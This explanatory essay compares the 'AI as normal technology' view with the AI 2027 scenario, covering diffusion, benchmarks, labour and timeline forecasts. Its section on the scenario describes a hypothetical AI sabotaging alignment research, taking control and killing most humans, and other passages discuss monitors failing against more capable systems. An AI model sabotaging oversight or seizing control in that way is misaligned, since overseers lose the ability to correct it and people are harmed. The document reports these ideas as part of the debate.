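# AI as a normal technology: how fast advanced AI will spread and whether institutions can adapt

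## What diffusion means and how the debate began

"AI as normal technology" is a view about how fast artificial intelligence will change the world. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set it out in April 2025 in an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They think AI is a powerful tool, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its large effects to take decades to arrive and believe people can keep it under control. The rival view, which they call the superintelligence view, is that AI may soon far exceed human abilities and act as an independent agent, in which case the history of electricity is a poor guide. Much of the argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through a society.

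### From a new method to a changed industry

A headline such as "AI can now write software" may refer to a laboratory result, a product on sale, the habits of some programmers or the state of the whole software industry. These change at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a separate term for each in their Knight Institute essay. Invention is the development of new AI methods that make systems more capable. Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

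Programming shows all four. The invention is the large language model, a neural network that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next and can therefore produce working code. The model alone is of limited use to a programmer. The innovation is an editor built around it that selects the relevant files, passes them to the model, runs tests on the code it returns and displays the changes for approval. Adoption comes when a programmer at, say, an insurance company decides to work with the editor. She may be slower for the first few weeks, while she learns which jobs she can hand over and which mistakes to look for.

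Diffusion begins as her colleagues, and then other firms, do the same. It continues long after most of them have installed the editor, because firms change how they work when code costs less to produce. They may need more people to check software and fewer to write it, they hire differently, and they build programs that nobody would have paid for before. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, use the same example and divide diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. The stages also feed back into each other, since the makers of the editor learn what to fix from the people who use it.

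Each stage needs its own measure. Narayanan's slides pair invention with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), innovation with "uplift" studies of how much a product helps people at their work, early adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators. A good result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. The best-known benchmark figure in this debate is the "50% time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task that an AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Even as a measure of capability, it needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.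 Most employers would also want an AI that succeeds well over half the time.

Software complicates the picture because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, which makers of electric motors could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because access matters less than how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They cite the "thinking" models in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with a switch that chose the model automatically. So a better product can quickly remove a real barrier to adoption, depending on whether the barrier lies in the product's design or in the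 organisations around it.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then speeding up, then levelling off as few non-users remain. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms and 10 of them use the coding editor. Each year, every firm that uses it demonstrates it to one other firm chosen at random, which adopts it if it hasn't already. If *x* is the share of firms that use the editor, the share a year later is *x* + *x*(1 − *x*). The first *x* is the share already using the editor. The second term is the share giving demonstrations, *x*, multiplied by the chance that each demonstration reaches a firm without the editor, 1 − *x*.

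| Year | Firms using the editor | New users that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 39 | 19 |
| 3 | 77 | 38 |
| 4 | 149 | 72 |
| 5 | 275 | 126 |
| 6 | 474 | 199 |
| 7 | 724 | 250 |
| 8 | 924 | 200 |
| 9 | 994 | 70 |

(The last column gives the differences between the rounded totals.) The number of users almost doubles each year for the first few years, and an observer in year 3 who had only these counts could not tell whether the total would level off at 200 firms or at 1,000. She also could not tell how long adoption would take if the demonstrations later became more or less persuasive. Real adoption has causes besides imitation. Firms differ in how much they would gain from the change and how much it would cost them, and those whose gains most exceed their costs tend to adopt first.

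The curve also leaves out how much each firm uses the editor. In year 6 nearly half the firms use it, but if each does so for 2% of its working hours, the editor is involved in less than 1% of the industry's work. People who look at the number of users can therefore disagree with people who look at hours about whether diffusion is fast, and much of the dispute over generative AI is of this kind.

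### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose when many industries use it, when it keeps improving long after its introduction, and when it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The electric motor, for example, led to new machines, new factory layouts and household appliances. A better drill bit is not general-purpose, because it only lets a factory make the same holes faster. Since the larger gains from a general-purpose technology depend on further inventions, it has a separate S-curve for each use, and these curves start at different dates.

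Both sides of the debate place AI at least in this class, but they dispute whether it will stay there. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task. Machine learning, for instance, replaced hand-written rules with examples. They accept that this progress will continue, but doubt that it will soon remove the need for people to develop applications.

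### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

That point is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Knight Institute essay discusses one common definition, a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the set of valuable tasks keeps changing, because once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people turn to other work, which the definition must then include. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the two camps later wrote together in Asterisk, uses a stricter definition. It defines "strong AGI" as a system that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply.

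Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of it incoherent because it conflates what a system can do with how much power it has over its surroundings.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. The loop might speed up dramatically, or it might stall for lack of something that better design cannot supply, such as data from real-world use. The camps' deepest technical disagreement is perhaps over which will happen.

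### Two texts of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, describes a fictional company whose AI systems speed up its own research until, within about two years, they surpass humans at all tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had been a researcher at OpenAI, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called the scenario their best guess at what superhuman AI might look like, and predicted that its impact over the following decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives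 people specific hypotheses to examine, even when that particular story is improbable.

The Knight Institute essay appeared the same month, and others soon paired the two. On 6 May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation held a debate between the two visions, which dkalish summarised for non-specialists in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. By June the British magazine Prospect had also paired them, in *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). The journalist Ezra Klein used the papers to represent "two different visions" of the coming years, a phrase that the political scientist Henry Farrell took up in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

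The contrast between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is fair on the main point. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory, while in *AI as Normal Technology* progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. Casting the two as believers against sceptics is less fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor never meant "normal" to suggest that AI's effects would be small. They have since written that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title if it had conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

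Governments cannot wait to see who is right, because a measure that looks prudent on one view can look harmful on the other. One example is a rule that lets only a few licensed companies train the most powerful models, a form of what the debate calls nonproliferation. If AI may soon escape human control, having fewer developers reduces the chances of a fatal mistake and allows more time to prevent one. If AI is a normal technology, the same rule concentrates power in a few companies and the state, and gives everyone else less practice in coping with misuse. Narayanan argues that it would also make any shocks more sudden. He and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover.

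The opposite mistake would also do harm. Resilience depends on courts, regulators and firms learning from failures small enough to survive. That is a reasonable plan if, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. It helps much less if the decisive change happens inside a company that has automated its own research, before the public has a product to react to. The Knight Institute essay treats reducing this uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, which seems sensible whichever side one favours.

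### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems are now far stronger than those of April 2025. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check step by step, and a day later volunteers certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In software, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of the longest time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released ten weeks apart, though with a wide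 margin of error, and models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are weaker on tasks where answers cannot be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI is also speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relays METR's finding that the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders cannot fully examine that judgement, because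 Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

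## The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these results and keep their forecast, because it does not assume that AI progress will slow. In their account, a technology's effects are delayed mostly by work outside the technology itself, and a better model leaves most of that work undone. Someone has to build products from the technology, people have to learn to use them, and firms and laws have to change around them.

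When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they are describing present AI as a tool, predicting that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommending that people treat it as one and keep control of it. They think people can do this without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another, for example by agreeing that today's chatbots are tools but expecting their successors to be something else. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction" because they think political and institutional choices could still lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

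Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean mundane. It does not mean predictable either, since they include the popularity of AI companions among the effects that surprised most observers. Watters (2026) resists the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education that treats calling AI "normal" as at least partly a rhetorical move.

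### Speed limits from the laboratory to the law

Different obstacles slow each stage between a new method and a changed economy, and Narayanan lists some of them in his slides. Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas. Companies struggle to turn a working demonstration into a product that customers can depend on. Users need time to learn, and they hold back where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations, laws and norms usually take longest to change.

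Narayanan and Kapoor argue that herding among researchers limits the speed of AI research itself. The number of machine-learning papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they doubt that ideas turn over nearly as fast. They note that the field neglected neural networks for decades, and they cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. This is the least important of their speed limits, because they say their argument for slow impact would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. That argument therefore has to rest on the later stages.

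"AI as Normal Technology" uses a "ladder of generality" to describe how computing methods are turned into products, with each higher rung reducing the work needed for a new task. With large language models, a written instruction is sometimes enough. Building a translation app, once a serious project, has become almost trivial. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours from little more than the rules. These examples do not establish that the trend will continue until a single system can do everything without anyone developing applications.

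Narayanan and Kapoor think the trend breaks down for tasks that are hard to simulate and where errors can do serious harm. A chess program can lose a million practice games without harming anyone, but a self-driving car has to learn gradually on real roads. Much of the knowledge in a company is also tacit. An experienced claims handler at an insurer may know which garages inflate their bills without ever having written it down. A model has to learn such things through use, often separately in each firm, because firms are reluctant to share sensitive data. Other knowledge, such as the effects of a new drug or economic policy, does not exist until somebody runs experiments on people, and societies limit how fast those can proceed.

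Even where errors do little harm, a general method is only part of a product. AI researchers use the term "bitter lesson" for the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for methods but say it has never been close to true for products. Social media feeds, for example, run on fairly general machine-learning models, but the software around those models can reach a million lines.

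A million lines is less of an obstacle than it was in April 2025. In a September 2026 note on Substack, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies and teams. He adds that they ship software only moderately faster and that the benefit to its users remains unclear. His explanation is that writing code was never the main constraint. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, divides software engineering into three layers:

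- **Decide:** understanding what customers need and planning what to build.
- **Execute:** coding and debugging, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work.
- **Deliver:** testing, integration, maintenance, and understanding the code well enough to answer for it.

The share of a job that AI speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI speeds up a share *s* of a job by a factor *k* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). Suppose coding takes up a third of a 30-day project, or 10 days. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes 21 days. Even if coding becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 20 days, so better AI coding can make the team at most one and a half times as fast. To work ten times as fast, the team would need AI to take over at least 90% of the job.

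This is the best reason to think that impact can stay slow while methods advance quickly, but the ceiling holds only as long as AI doesn't shorten the other 20 days. Narayanan thinks the first and last layers are, if anything, growing. Someone who expects AI to interview the customers, plan the product and maintain it will reject the premise, and the arithmetic then gives them no reason to expect slow impact.

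### What a high score shows

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks make AI look closer to transforming the economy than it is, because the benchmarks have poor construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Their example is the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers. The exam emphasises legal knowledge, which a language model is good at retrieving, and gives much less weight to skills that are hard to examine on a computer.

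The same divide exists within legal work. Sorting requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to test because it involves strategy, about which good lawyers disagree. If this holds generally, the tasks that are easiest to turn into benchmarks are also among the least important to automate, and average scores will overstate real usefulness. The same error can affect forecasts. At the time of the essay, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science.

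Narayanan's team has since measured the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. An agent might score 70% on a benchmark because it always succeeds at seven tasks in ten, and a firm could safely give it those seven. Another might score 70% because it fails at any task three times in ten, without warning, and a firm could hardly let it do anything important unsupervised. The agent benchmarks that the team examined did not distinguish the two. The team scored models from three leading companies, released over about two years, on consistency, robustness to small changes, ability to recognize their own mistakes, and how much damage they did when they failed. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

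That is useful evidence for a capability-reliability gap, though it also shows reliability improving. The wider argument about benchmarks gives no reason to expect slow change. If test scores are a poor guide to economic impact, they give little reason to expect sudden change, but the case for slow change still has to come from the speed limits.

### Where human work goes

Even if AI gets past these barriers in one task after another, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect human labour to become superfluous. They expect people to move from tasks that machines have made cheap to work that machines cannot yet do, some of which may not exist today. Cheaper services can also increase demand. In the keynote, Narayanan points out that AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers. He also says that machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number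 of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more unusual prediction is that a growing share of jobs will involve specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does it. Specifying exactly what is wanted can take a lot of effort, as it does when commissioning software from an outside firm. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Most jobs before it were manual labour, but many factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Truck driving may change similarly. They quote Karen Levy's account of the job, in which drivers also check that food stays cold, carry out safety inspections, make repairs and handle paperwork, much of which is harder to automate than motorway driving.

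"AI as Normal Technology" argues that market forces will do most to keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation should reinforce this incentive. The paper does not propose that a person approve every decision, since that would either waste the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve decisions without really reviewing them.

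Narayanan made the prediction more specific in 2026. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, excerpted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling 2026), he says that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. Humans will keep the "interstitial" tasks, such as working out what to do next in a situation nobody has faced before, because people will be unwilling to trust AI with "unknown unknowns". This reasoning relies more on human caution than on the limits of machines, so the prediction depends on whether firms stay cautious under pressure from competitors.

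### Which conclusions need which premises

Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety cases have little in common beyond a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible. The economic case is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety case is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. A reader can accept one case and doubt the other without contradiction.

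| Conclusion | Main premise | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Large economic effects take decades | Products, habits and organisations change slowly, and better models do little to speed them up | AI that builds its own applications and fits into firms without much redesign |
| Benchmark gains say little about impact | Tests favour tasks with clear answers | Realistic trials with professionals in which the gains match the scores |
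| People keep most of their work | Value moves to tasks that machines have not taken over | AI that takes over new tasks as fast as they appear, including oversight |
| People keep control | Firms and governments limit what AI systems may do | Firms that hand over control to keep up with rivals, or systems that get round the limits |

If the conclusion about benchmarks were wrong, it would not weaken the others much. The conclusion about control could be wrong even if the economic forecast were right. For instance, one company could lose control of a powerful system while most of the economy was still learning to use chatbots.

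Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They reject numerical estimates of AI risk because, they argue, there is no set of similar past events or precise model from which to derive them. Their position is consistent, but a median doesn't show how likely the extremes are. A government that accepts their forecast as the middle case still has to decide how much to spend on protecting against a much worse one.

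### How the authors have restated the view

Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In their September 2025 guide, the authors wrote that anyone whom GPT-5 had pushed towards their view had perhaps not understood it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. For the same reason, they added, a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

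The guide also stated the core of the thesis, which is that a long causal chain runs from better AI to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so people have many chances to shape them. Narayanan and Kapoor called this "a very weak claim" and said that anyone who accepts this causal picture already subscribes to the normal technology view. They argued that the view would hold even if AI could improve itself, since many of the limits on such systems are external, and they thought the field was nowhere close to building one. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

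By 2026 Narayanan was giving that possibility more attention. The abstract for a seminar he was to give in May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), opens with the statement that the automation of most cognitive labour "is worth taking seriously". In the July keynote he defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took seriously the companies that say they are racing towards recursive self-improvement, and thought a near-term version might make AI systems much faster and more efficient.

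Narayanan's economic forecast hardly changed. He told the audience that present models could already transform the economy without further improvement, but that removing the obstacles to using them might take a couple of decades. His view on control changed more. In the September note he wrote that people could lose control of AI through "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop without human involvement. He called such loops a more important and more tractable target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. Such a rule would govern how companies develop AI, whereas the guide had advised readers to concentrate on deployment.

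The journalist Ezra Klein gave a bolder version of the view when he interviewed Narayanan on 9 October for *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. According to the episode's introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as similar enough to earlier technological upheavals that people already know roughly how to handle it. In *at a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are expanding the original into their next book, which they had planned to publish in 2027.

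### Could anything refute it?

After so many clarifications, it is fair to ask what the view rules out. Its proponents report that many readers find it almost tautological, and that the *AI 2027* group considers their lack of concrete scenarios for 2035 or 2045 a defect. If no breakthrough in capability counts against the view, then neither does the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and neither would a much greater feat.

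Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems tautological to the people who hold it. They think detailed scenarios make sense only within the rival worldview, because human choices leave the future too open, and they try to be concrete where they think they can be. They prefer to measure the present, and plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough for transformative effects in particular fields. They say that agents passing those thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. They also accept that if they are wrong, their whole view is probably wrong.

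The original essay makes predictions that could prove wrong. For example, it predicts that diffusion will stay slow in tasks where errors have serious consequences, and that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The reply works less well for the guide's stripped-down thesis that AI has its effects through deployment. Many people who expect upheaval by 2030 could agree with that thesis, since the causal chain it describes could run its course in two years. The essay's substantive claim is that the process will take decades, and a reader can accept the weaker thesis without accepting that timescale.

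"Unless and until" has a similar weakness. Narayanan described the discontinuity as one that makes future impacts look very different from past ones, so the framework can hardly fail, because any sufficiently sudden change would count as the exception. But later in the same talk he made a claim that is much easier to disprove, that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory, even recursive self-improvement, will suddenly put everyone out of work. Several companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, so this claim may be tested long before the decades have passed.

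## The case that AI will break the pattern

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects a company to achieve recursive self-improvement within a few years. A system that has taken over AI research could then become far more capable before insurers and hospitals have reorganised around the previous version.

### How the scenario runs

In *AI 2027*, most of the progress before 2027 comes from AI getting better at writing code. In Lifland's summary in the AXRP interview, AI makes the leading company's software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. A year later, the company's systems have almost fully automated coding, and China steals the leading model, which intensifies its race with the United States. Recursive self-improvement then takes the company from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. Adoption by ordinary firms plays almost no part in this progress.

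The government gets involved as it realizes what the company has, and the company wants its help with security. Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it aligned, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the ending that the scenario's writers considered more likely, the company does not slow down. Its AI spreads through government, robots build more robots, and by 2030 the AI controls nearly everything and kills almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the other ending, a delay of a few months is enough to produce an aligned AI. Lifland says the group tried to write a safer version, with more time to solve alignment, but could not make the geopolitics realistic.

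The scenario depends most on the step from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland, a co-author, accepts that diminishing returns to research could slow this step. His median estimate for it is two years, but he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to the Knight Institute essay, disputes six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that "speculative" risks deserve less attention, and that distant risks can wait.

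Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, while the speed of adoption depends on the most aggressive ones. A hospital that wants a tool for predicting sepsis has to approve it, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type the plan into a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

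The group attributes this to AI being unusually general and, in some ways, humanlike. A lawyer who knows how to consult a paralegal needs little training to consult a chatbot, and many people use chatbots against company policy. Developers can be as incautious as users. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it offline, then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

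These examples show that use can spread quickly without institutional approval. They are weaker evidence about the effects of that use, since a doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot still signs the prescription, and the hospital's staffing and liability do not change. The group answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because a government aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. It suspects this happened in April 2025, when leading chatbots recommended much the same formula as the one used for the new American tariffs. The government denied it.

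Most firms could adopt AI slowly without upsetting the group's forecast, which relies mainly on three adopters:

- **AI companies** are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, so little stops them from applying each new model to their own research.
- **Governments** can change the rules that slow everyone else down. In one survey, 51% of government employees already used AI at least several times a week.
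- **The military** depends on models from civilian companies, which could make governments reluctant to restrain those companies.

The group concedes that factories and robots face more barriers, but expects very capable AI to help remove those barriers. If this is right, slow adoption by insurers is little evidence against the forecast. But the forecast then depends heavily on AI automating research, because giving officials today's chatbots would not cause the same upheaval.

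### Learning from less data

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how slowly AI learns when mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades largely because AI needs far more examples than people do. It sees no reason for future systems to remain so inefficient or to stop improving at the human level. Similarly, it argues that an AI system that learned efficiently enough might learn a good deal of social science from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day.

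One reader, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, commented on the post that data efficiency may not explain how teenagers learn to drive in twenty hours. Motorcyclists learn to steer briefly left in order to turn right, usually without noticing. The reader suspects that they are connecting abilities that evolved for balance to new controls. If so, most of the learning happened before the twenty hours began. But an AI could also start with abilities it learned elsewhere, so the objection weakens the example more than the conclusion.

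Some delays would remain even for an AI that learned perfectly. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, an AI that needs only one trial would still have to wait five years for the result, unless it could predict it from other evidence.

### Continuous growth can still be steep

The Knight Institute essay predicts that automation will play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

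Suppose the length of task that an AI can complete doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. The first *n* doublings would then take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. After one year, the task length would have doubled three times, the same as if every doubling took four months. After three years, it would have doubled 21 times instead of nine, and any number of doublings would fit within 40 months. If each doubling took 99% as long as the last, that limit would be 400 months, or about 33 years.

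Lifland's forecasting model includes a similar assumption, that each doubling of AI's time horizon needs less "effective compute" than the last. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data. His original model gave this kind of acceleration 45% weight, which he later raised to about 90%. He told AXRP that his belief in it depends little on past data. He reasons that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and that steady doubling can never reach infinity. But this argument gives little basis for predicting when the acceleration becomes strong, and Lifland acknowledges that the choice of rate can move his dates a lot.

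### Is superintelligence a meaningful idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no clear definition across species and cannot be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project responds by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses such arguments to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

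The parody is a good answer to the charge that superintelligence is meaningless, but it does not show that superintelligence is possible. The group also responds to the prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, arguing that the best human performance keeps rising. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters. Philip Tetlock's research later identified "superforecasters", and teams with better tools then improved on individuals. The group admits that forecasting might still be close to its limit. The reader who taught motorcycling added that human records tend to improve by shrinking margins, which is evidence that today's best can be beaten but not evidence of runaway improvement.

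### Control, speculation and delay

The group's other objections are about how to prepare. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is near human level, and in *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it doubts that such measures would hold against an AI much more capable than its overseers. It notes that spy agencies have excellent computer security and still have to worry that their own staff might work for the enemy.

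Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research could show that the true risk is zero, which they think is not the case for nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The group also notes that in early 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a COVID pandemic because the case for it relied on unproven assumptions. This is a strong argument against treating an uncertain risk as zero. It is less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor do that, and the group acknowledges that it is inferring that they recommend it.

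The group thinks some preparation should start now even if dangerous AI is 50 or 100 years away, because problems such as antibiotic resistance would have been easier to deal with decades ago. It still describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies, since both sides want measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how its authors' median forecasts changed up to January 2026. The group's usual milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is close to strong AGI.

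| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(The April 2026 entries subtract the year and a half by which the authors said their medians had moved.)

The forecast dates moved later in 2025 partly because the group corrected its model. Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, with finding problems in it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

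Faster progress in coding then reversed the trend. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new measurements led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his requirement for automated coding from AI that succeeds 80% of the time at three-year tasks to AI that does so at one-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland recorded his AXRP interview before this update, so the medians he gives there were already out of date when it appeared in August 2026.

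In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. By August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%, though China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario predicted.

The August update also introduced a new way to forecast automated coding, which the group defines as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. He put the threshold for automated coding at 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

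A reader of the AI Futures Project's update questioned that threshold, because a tool that multiplies a programmer's output produces nothing without a programmer. By the same arithmetic as in the 30-day project, a twentyfold speed-up means AI has taken over at least 95% of the work, but the company still needs someone for the rest. Someone replied that AI will keep taking on more of the coding until it can do all of it. That is plausible, but the trend in assisted work does not show how hard the last few per cent will be to automate. Another reader quoted Kokotajlo's August median for top-expert AI as November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027.

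On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts to earlier dates again. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's October assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

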